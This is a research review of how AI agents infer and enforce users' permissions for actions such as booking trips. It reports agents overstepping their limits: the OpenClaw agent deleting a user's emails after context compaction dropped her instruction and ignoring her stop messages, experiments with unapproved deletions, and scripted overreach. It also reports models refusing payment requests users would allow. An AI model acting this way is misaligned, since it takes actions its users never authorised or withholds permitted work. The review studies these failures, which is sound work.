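Condensing a user's answers doesn't seem to make predictions much less accurate. *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions* (Fawaz, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to turn people's past answers about privacy into short written profiles, testing and rewriting each profile until it could reproduce those answers. The profiles predicted other answers by the same people about as well as the full record did, with up to 87% accuracy, while taking up 80% to 95% less space in the prompt. They worked better when they were based on decisions about concrete cases.

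### Predicting what real people would allow

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran the fullest test with real people in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*. They asked 205 Americans to imagine training a personal assistant. Each participant saw 20 requests, such as retrieving last year's tax details, and decided whether the assistant could share each piece of data involved. The options were "always share", "yes, but ask me next time", "no, but ask me next time" and "never share". In a quarter of the requests, some of the data was unnecessary.

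The study then tested three ways to predict the decisions. The first gave a language model the participant's background and earlier decisions. The second used collaborative filtering, which finds people who made similar decisions and predicts the same choice they made. The third combined the two by giving the language model the most confident predictions from collaborative filtering. The combination was right 85.1% of the time, slightly more often than the language model alone (84.4%) or collaborative filtering alone (83.3%).

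Without any earlier decisions, the combined method was right 66.9% of the time. A program that always said yes would have done better, scoring 69%, because participants had said yes in 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions in the test. Giving the model decisions from one to four earlier requests raised its accuracy by 10.8 points, to 77.7%. This is encouraging for asking in advance, since an agent could ask a user about that many situations in a few minutes, although each request involved separate decisions about several pieces of data.

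The combined model was right on 94.4% of its high-confidence predictions, but these covered only 25.9% of the decisions. An agent that acted only on these predictions would make about 26 of every 100 decisions itself, get one or two of them wrong, and refer the other 74 to the user. The overall figures imply that the model would have been right on about 82% of those 74. Collaborative filtering alone did slightly better on its high-confidence predictions, with 95.8% accuracy on 27.3% of decisions.

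The test also left out every decision where the participant had chosen to be asked next time. On average, people said "always" to about 34% of the data and "never" to about 11%, so they wanted to be asked again about more than half of it. The 85.1% therefore measures only how well a model predicts decisions that people were willing to settle permanently. It may do worse on the rest, where people were perhaps less sure.

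Accuracy varied widely between participants. The model's predictions were all correct for about one participant in eight. For one who shared freely about travel and health but not about money or shopping, it was right 49.0% of the time, because it kept applying habits from one area to the other. Accuracy also depended on the kind of data. The model was nearly always right about hobbies and fitness goals. For payment details, which a booking agent needs far more often, its accuracy was 59.1%, and it refused 87.5% of the requests that participants would have allowed.

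Even a model that predicted people's answers perfectly would reproduce their mistakes. When participants wrongly believed that a piece of data was necessary, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time. The scenarios were also all imaginary, so the study shows how well a model can predict one hypothetical answer from others, not what people do when an agent really sends their passport to a hotel.

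Cui and colleagues tested PATH on the same data, with 51 participants held out, and counted only "always share" as permission. PATH's AUC was 0.677, level with the best competing method but well below its results on simulated and AI-generated users. Its F1 score was the best of the five methods at 0.41 out of 1, but that is too low for an agent to act on. F1 combines the share of "allow" predictions that were right with the share of granted permissions that the method found. The results suggest that background information, which was all PATH had, isn't enough.

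*PrivacySim* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) reached the same conclusion on a larger scale. Nine language models were given the backgrounds and stated privacy attitudes of 1,000 real people from five earlier studies, but none of their decisions about sharing data. The best model predicted 40.4% of those decisions correctly. Most of the answers were on four- or five-point scales, so this isn't comparable with Wu's 85.1% on a choice between allowing and refusing. Within the study, giving the models a person's experience with AI and attitudes to privacy raised their average accuracy by only 3.3 percentage points over giving them no information about the person. Attitudes alone often helped less than experience alone, because people who say they worry about privacy often share their data anyway. Larger models and longer reasoning made almost no difference.

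An agent with time for only three questions should ask about specific cases, such as whether it may give a hotel the user's passport number, rather than how much the user cares about privacy.

### When to ask instead of inferring

Suppose the agent puts the chance that the researcher would approve of an action at p. The action is worth g if she approves and −h if she objects, doing nothing is worth 0, and asking her costs c. If she would answer at once and accurately, the three choices are worth

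act: p × g − (1 − p) × h

ask: p × g − c

do nothing: 0

Acting beats asking when (1 − p) × h is less than c, which means p is above 1 − c/h. Doing nothing beats asking when p is below c/g. Between these limits, the agent should ask. If the researcher is asleep and the decision can't wait, the agent can't ask, so it should act if p is above h/(g + h) and otherwise do nothing. The table uses the same invented values as before, with c = 0.5.

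| Action | Act without asking if p is above | Do nothing without asking if p is below | If she can't be reached, act if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book a trip over budget (g = 10, h = 20) | 97.5% | 5% | 67% |
| Enter her passport number (g = 5, h = 200) | 99.75% | 10% | 97.6% |

When Wu's combined model predicted that a participant would allow something, it was right 92.8% of the time. By these figures, an agent with that accuracy should still ask about the budget if the researcher is awake, and could book if she isn't. It shouldn't enter the passport number in either case. A single confidence threshold for every decision would be too strict for booking or too lax for entering the passport number.

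The agent can find out where its inferences are weak before the researcher leaves for the night. It can list the situations it expects, predict her answer to each, and ask her about those where its confidence falls between the limits.

All of this requires a believable value for p, and language models are poor at detecting when they lack one. Flemings and colleagues took 60 answers from each of 500 people in a survey about smart-home assistants and had GPT-5 use them to judge ten new requests per person. GPT-5 could reply "undetermined" whenever the earlier answers didn't settle a request, but it decided 4,921 of the 5,000. ARIEL, which uses the same model but decides a request only when an earlier answer implies the new one, decided 3,810 and left 1,190 for the user.

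ARIEL's F1 score for allowing requests was 87.4%, compared with 79.0% for GPT-5 when it had to decide every case. Most of that improvement came from ARIEL leaving undecided the requests that GPT-5 was more likely to get wrong. GPT-5 without ARIEL scored 85.7% on the 3,810 requests that ARIEL decided and 60.4% on the other 1,190. This is good evidence that a simple logical test can find the cases a language model is likely to get wrong, even if it adds little to the model's judgment on the rest.

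In a sample of 20 errors by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 14 came from treating different things as equivalent, such as assuming that a person who shared contacts with close friends and parents would also share them with housemates. In five others, the model found no earlier answer that settled the case and refused the request instead of reporting that none did. Asking the model to explain its reasoning before predicting made its predictions worse.

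ARIEL made some of the same mistakes. Half of its sampled errors came from rankings built on too little information, for example when housemates appeared only once in a person's earlier answers. Another quarter involved conflicting answers from the same person. With 20 earlier answers instead of 60, ARIEL stayed nearly as accurate but could decide far fewer requests. A user who answers three questions before bed will give an agent very little information, so one as cautious as ARIEL would leave most decisions until morning.

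Fawaz and colleagues suggest asking users for more information when their answers conflict. An agent could tell the researcher that she let one hotel have her phone number but refused another, and ask why. Her explanation would probably help the agent more than a third yes-or-no answer.

### Wrongly allowing and wrongly refusing

Accuracy counts every mistake equally. A program that always says yes would score 69% on Wu's data, even though it would allow everything it should refuse. The table therefore gives separate rates for wrongly allowing and wrongly refusing. The rates are for Wu's combined model, broken down by how many of the participant's earlier requests it could use.

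| Earlier requests | Share of refusals that the model wrongly allowed | Share of permissions that it wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.6% | 34.3% |
| 1–4 | 25.4% | 20.9% |
| 4–16 | 15.2% | 14.8% |

The first few requests reduced wrongful refusals by about 13 percentage points, but wrongful permissions by only about five. It takes many more to stop the agent from doing things the user would object to, and those mistakes are usually harder to undo.

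How much each error matters depends on the stakes. With the full history, the model is 85.1% accurate, and its error rates correspond to about 350 wrongful permissions and 780 wrongful refusals in 7,563 decisions. If every decision were like going over budget, where a wrongful permission loses 20 and a wrongful refusal forgoes 10, the model would lose about 14,800, compared with 52,440 for refusing everything. If every decision were like the passport number, with losses of 200 and 5, the model would lose about 74,000, nearly three times the 26,220 lost by refusing everything.

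If a developer makes the model allow a request only when it is more confident, it will wrongly allow fewer requests but wrongly refuse more. Wu's team set the confidence threshold for collaborative filtering so that the two error rates were equal. That is a reasonable way to compare methods, but a poor setting for an agent that handles passports.

### Situations unlike any in the data

A Gaussian process returns to its starting estimate when it has no similar earlier cases, and its high variance shows that this has happened. Most other methods make such failures less obvious. CAPE can predict only the preferences on its list, and PATH only the permissions in its hierarchy. Collaborative filtering cannot predict preferences about a kind of data that no one has yet been asked to share. A language model will give a plausible answer about anything, so it is the most useful of these methods in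 a new situation, but its mistakes are also the hardest to notice.

CLIPR's results show that a known preference can carry over to a new setting, but not what happens when a situation depends on something the agent never learned about. Its unfamiliar scenarios introduced new objects, new people and places outside the kitchen, but each still depended on one of the same seven preferences, such as hot or cold drinks, that the familiar scenarios covered. All three methods in the study also scored higher on the unfamiliar scenarios, so these can't have been much harder.

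Data can also become outdated. Fawaz and colleagues built profiles from one survey and compared them with a different survey. The profiles reproduced the overall pattern of answers when the surveys were a few years apart, but did worse when the gap was nearly a decade, as technology and public attitudes had changed.

Suppose that after the agent books the trip, the airline offers $300 to anyone who will move to a flight the next day and reply within the hour. The researcher has answered questions about overspending and layovers, but none about arriving a day late, and the agent may not have the date of her talk. A language model could still easily infer from her answers that she puts up with inconvenience to save money, and accept the offer. One test is to have the agent name the particular answer that settles whether to accept, as ARIEL must. If it can't, as here, it should let the offer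 lapse and tell her about it in the morning.

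## Turning answers into rules the agent follows

The researcher said that the agent may spend up to $1,300 if nothing within $1,200 fits. For that answer to affect a purchase at three in the morning, the agent has to store it, recognize that it applies to the fare it has found, and reconcile it with anything else she has said. Something also has to stop the agent if it tries to do more than she allowed.

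### Storing the answer

The agent can leave the user's answer in the conversation, where the model reads it along with everything else. It can also copy the answer into a preference profile or turn it into a standing rule, set in advance, that allows a kind of action, forbids it, or requires the agent to ask first. A standing rule may be a sentence in the model's instructions or a setting in a separate program that checks each action before the agent takes it.

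The first option is fragile, as Summer Yue, who directs safety and alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, found in February 2026. She asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox. In posts quoted by Willison (2026), she explains that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the software replaces a long conversation with a summary to make room. The summary left out her instruction, and the agent began deleting emails. It ignored messages from her phone such as "Stop don't do anything", and she had to run to her computer to stop it. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* puts the loss at hundreds of emails. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech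 gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, reports that she called it a "rookie mistake".

The explanation is Yue's own, but an experiment makes it plausible. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a similar instruction to an agent built on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, in 100 sessions. The agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, when the user sent a message such as "continue", it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. The instruction was missing from the summary in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) where the instruction survived. When the user repeated the instruction straight after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions, so a model can break a rule it has just read.

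In larger tests by the same researchers, mostly with small open models, compaction preserved only 17% of such instructions on average. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 81% in 44 real coding sessions from the collection that Baumann's team assembled. The summaries dropped 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can reread its files to see what it is building, but an instruction like "don't touch the database" may exist only in the conversation.

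Most answers to hypothetical questions are hard for the agent to recover if they are lost in compaction. The agent could see from a half-finished booking which hotel it had chosen, but not that the researcher had forbidden it to enter her passport number.

The obvious remedy is to store such answers separately so that summarizing can't remove them. In Wang and colleagues' version, a small model reads each of the user's messages and copies any constraint into a list, which the software adds to every summary. The list included over 90% of the constraints. In tests with two possible actions, compliance rose from about 54%, hardly better than guessing, to between 93% and 96%.

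Preference profiles can also cause errors when they lose detail or go out of date. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes "authority collapse", in which a memory system condensing its notes keeps a claim but drops the limits on its use. An agent would make this mistake if it turned the researcher's "$100 over is fine" into "she is relaxed about money". Authority collapse occurred in 48 of 49 tested combinations of memory system and model. Labelling each memory with what it authorised eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions. When facts had reversed, systems that only added entries did worse than having no memory, while systems that revoked contradicted entries stayed accurate.

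A better entry for the trip would be "For this trip only, the total can go up to $1,300, but only if nothing within $1,200 fits. She gave this answer herself this evening and was sure of it."

### Recognising that an answer applies

Even when the user's answer is in its context, a model may fail to apply it. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduces PrefEval, a test in which a user states a preference, talks about other things, and then makes a request for which an ordinary answer would go against that preference. For example, someone who dislikes jazz asks what to do in New Orleans. After only ten turns of unrelated conversation, most models followed the preference less than 10% of the time.

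The models could often still use preferences they had failed to follow. On questions about restaurants for travellers, adding one sentence reminding the model to consider the user's preferences raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score from 7% to 91%, and o1-preview's from 50% to 98%. After 300 turns, the reminder still worked for o1-preview but no longer for Gemini. These models date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. Still, a reminder takes only one sentence, and an agent's software could add one before every purchase as a precaution.

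Later tests are harder. *Know Me, Respond to Me* (2025) introduced PersonaMem, which follows 20 invented people whose preferences change as things happen to them. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025) has over 1,000 invented people who mostly reveal their preferences indirectly. *P-ContextBench* (Brown, Bari and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models had trouble with both. An agent that asks in advance avoids some of this difficulty, because the user states her preference outright.

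Models also make the opposite mistake of applying a preference where it doesn't belong. In *BenchPreS*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave ten models stored preferences, such as a liking for jokes and emojis, and had them write formal messages to people such as tax officials and loan officers. All ten could recall every preference, but GPT-5.2 applied 41% of the preferences it should have left out, and Gemini 3 Pro applied 86%. An instruction to use only suitable preferences reduced these figures to 22% and 13%, and the models still applied nearly as many of the suitable ones. Similarly, an agent might apply the researcher's $100 allowance to a trip it books for her colleague, which is a good reason to store "this trip only" with the answer.

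When an agent detects that a request conflicts with information it has about the user, it has to decide whether to comply, warn her, ask, suggest an alternative or refuse. For example, a user with diabetes might ask it to buy chocolate. Brown and colleagues tested this decision, along with four kinds of recall and inference, using the invented messages and calendars of 100 people. Across all five kinds of task, their strongest model scored 75.5% on average but earned full credit in all three attempts on only 34.7% of cases. The cheaper models did so in fewer than 6% of the conflict cases. The models had to infer the constraints from scattered clues, so a plainly stored answer should be easier to follow. The inconsistency is still worrying for an agent that gets only one attempt at a task such as buying a ticket.

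Refusals are especially hard to interpret. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed a programmer who had refused several requests from Codex. The agent stopped asking but continued in a different way, and the programmer couldn't tell whether this respected the refusals. If the researcher won't let a hotel site have her passport number, she may also object to the agent uploading a scan of the passport, or she may distrust only that site. The agent could ask her which she means while she is still awake.

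### When two rules conflict

Suppose the researcher has a general rule that the agent must ask before spending money, and has now said that it may book tonight for up to $1,300. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a permission program that applies the most restrictive matching rule. Under that program, the agent would still wait all night for her approval, so asking her the question that evening would have been pointless.

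An agent could instead treat a specific, later answer as an exception to a general rule, and use the more restrictive rule only when neither is clearly more specific. But the agent may see an exception the user never intended. It is safer to look for conflicts before the user leaves and ask about them, for example, "You normally want me to ask before I spend money. Should I make an exception for this booking?"

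### Enforcing a rule in software

Yue's instruction was only text, so nothing outside the model could enforce it. A separate program can block an action even if the model has forgotten the instruction. Claude Code has allow, ask and deny rules for particular tools, commands, files and websites. Codex combines fixed policies with a sandbox, an environment that limits what the agent can access.

Some answers are easy to enforce this way. A program can refuse any total above $1,300, but it can't easily check that "nothing within $1,200 fits", because that depends on what the agent searched for and what counts as fitting. It makes sense to put the spending limit in software and leave the condition to the model. If the model misjudges the condition, the researcher overspends by at most $100.

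Enforcing broader rules such as "never delete anything" requires identifying which tools delete things. Yan's program sits between the agent and its tools, which connect through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. When the program discovers a tool, Claude Sonnet 5 reads the tool's name, description and input format and labels what the tool can do. Three people also labelled 120 tools. On the 100 that Yan hadn't used to refine the model's instructions, the model agreed with the people's labels on the main action 90% of the time and on the complete set of actions 69% of the time.

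Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action. The program failed to stop 14% of the tools that the rule should have covered, and stopped 4% of the tools it should have allowed. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced the share of prohibited tools that could run without review from 14% to 11%, but raised unnecessary interruptions from 4% to 7%. This helped only a little because the model was confident about most of its mistakes. When Yan repeated the classification for ten difficult tools, five received different action labels.

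The test set deliberately included ambiguous and risky tools, so error rates may be lower in ordinary use, but Yan didn't test tools with descriptions written to mislead. The program labels each tool once, without looking at individual calls, so it would treat a $5 payment and a $5,000 payment alike. A tool that can both read and delete files therefore needs a check on each call before it runs.

### An experiment with rules set in advance

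Yan also tested how people use such rules. The experiment used labels Yan had checked by hand, so the classifier's mistakes couldn't affect it. In August 2026, 113 American adults who didn't work in the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of emails, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport, were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond those tasks.

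One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model reviewed the actions first. It allowed eight actions and passed ten to the user, including all seven cases of overreach, so users in both groups decided every case of overreach. The third group set four rules before the day began, choosing "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five necessary actions, such as adding a trip to the calendar, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

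| | Approved every action | Model reviewed first | Set four rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Permission prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, the advance rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving every action did (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than model review, but this difference wasn't statistically significant under the strictest correction for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of prompts, but it was unclear whether they reduced the total time. Any time saving might grow over a longer period, since people set the rules only once. All three groups completed most of the necessary actions and felt similarly in control.

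Participants left most decisions open, choosing "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. In this group, 148 of the 245 attempts at overreach went ahead. Participants approved 133 of these when the assistant asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

### Testing the explanation

Yan argues that "ask" lets people express a preference without committing to a decision. That explains why the rules blocked little by themselves, but not why, as the table shows, people who had set rules were more willing to approve overreach when the assistant asked.

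| Overreach, with share of prompts approved | Approved every action | Model reviewed first | Set four rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly about the trip | 21% | 30% | 48% |
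| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

Part of the gap arises because participants with a "never" rule, who would probably have refused, didn't receive a prompt. But even counting every attempt, 60% of the overreach went ahead in this group, compared with 40% among people who were asked to approve every action. Fewer prompts probably don't fully explain the difference either, because the model-review group received slightly fewer still. People who had set rules may have felt protected and looked less closely, but the experiment can't show whether they did.

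Yan also decided what counted as overreach, and included the airport call, which most people in every group approved and many would probably call helpful. Excluding that call, by Yan's counts, the advance rules would still have blocked less of the overreach than asking users to approve each action (45% compared with 68%), a slightly larger gap than before. The definition is a more serious problem for interpreting the result, because someone who reads "Add $12 travel insurance" and clicks "Allow" has arguably authorised it, even though the original task didn't.

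A better standard might be what participants had said they wanted. Before the simulated day, everyone answered eight hypothetical questions, two for each category, such as whether the assistant should buy an optional add-on they hadn't asked for. Later outcomes matched these answers about 75% of the time when people approved every action and 74% with model review. With advance rules, outcomes matched 3.3 percentage points less often than with model review, but that difference could easily be due to chance, so there is little sign by this measure that the rules served people worse.

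Another possible weakness is that Yan first assigned people to the three groups at random, then recruited more for the rules group alone. Excluding the later recruits widens the gap between the rules group and approving every action to 25 points (95% confidence interval 9.8 to 40.2). The extra recruitment therefore didn't create the result, although the purely randomised comparison includes only 16 people in the rules group.

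The most important limitation for an overnight agent is that participants were always there to answer. If they had been asleep, "ask" would have meant "wait until morning". Under the same rules, only the 15 automatic cases of overreach (6%) would have gone ahead. But Yan's counts imply that 182 of the 385 necessary actions would also have waited, including nearly every airport ride, so coarse rules would have been safe but not very useful. People who knew they would be away might have chosen "ask" less often, but the experiment didn't test this.

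It also didn't test whether specific hypothetical questions work better, because Yan never used the eight answers to set rules. Those answers do suggest that the categories were too broad. In 66 of 140 cases, participants in the rules group gave different answers to the two questions in a category, and 53 of these cases became "ask" rules. But breadth isn't the only obstacle, because some participants wouldn't commit to a rule for a whole category even after giving the same decisive answer to both questions. In another 22 cases, a participant answered "automatically" twice or "never" twice, and only 11 of these became the matching rule.

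Specific answers would also have bound people to choices that they later abandoned. Participants saw 56 prompts about overreach after answering "never" to the corresponding question, and they approved 24. If the assistant had treated the earlier answers as rules, it would have blocked those 24 actions. That might have protected people from a careless click or denied them something they had come to want. To find out which, a direct test could compare the four categories with rules such as "never buy travel extras I didn't ask for", and ask participants the next day which actions they regretted. Yan's participants reviewed the completed actions at the end, but they had little to regret because no real money or messages were involved.

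### What users want from permission systems

People seem more willing to say "never" about specific things. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners in the summer of 2026 and then surveyed 115. Of those who answered the survey's permission questions, 62% said they would never give an agent sensitive data and 56% would never give it full administrator access. Only 23% would never allow deletion, though 69% were less likely to allow it than other requests. In Yan's experiment, 10 of 35 people chose "never" for private information. The two groups differ in expertise and the survey recorded intentions rather than decisions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

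The practitioners were asked what they would change: 58% wanted a lasting record of what the agent had done, and 56% wanted finer control over what it could reach. Half already set limits before the agent starts. A third admitted they had become less careful with permission requests, and interviewees described clicking through familiar prompts when they were tired or in a hurry. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against treating repeated approval as a stable preference. This is a problem for systems such as Wu's, which predict permissions from earlier decisions. A user's answer to a question she had time to consider may be better evidence of what she wants than her repeated approvals.

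Some actions may need confirmation even when the user has given permission in advance. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw for five everyday tasks. When the agent emailed a professor, the students rated how much they wanted it to ask first at an average of 4.65 out of 5, compared with 2.4 to 2.85 for tasks such as finding a file or planning a schedule. All 20 named the lack of a confirmation step as a risk. One student had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but said it should have stopped for a review anyway.

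Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", meaning that the user is content with the work but wishes the agent had checked before acting. It also appeared on the planning task, where 8 of the 20 students were surprised that the agent had saved the schedule as a file without telling them. The researchers suspect that students trusted the agent less on the email task, and wanted more say, because the email couldn't be unsent and went to another person. With only one such task, though, they couldn't separate these causes from others. The most common request, made by 15 of the 20 students, was for better previews.

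If the researcher's trip also requires an email to the conference organisers, the permission she gave in the evening to send it may not cover the exact wording the agent writes overnight. Unless the email is urgent, the agent can leave it as a draft for her to read in the morning. But if a fare will be gone by then, the agent should tell her that when it asks for permission to buy.
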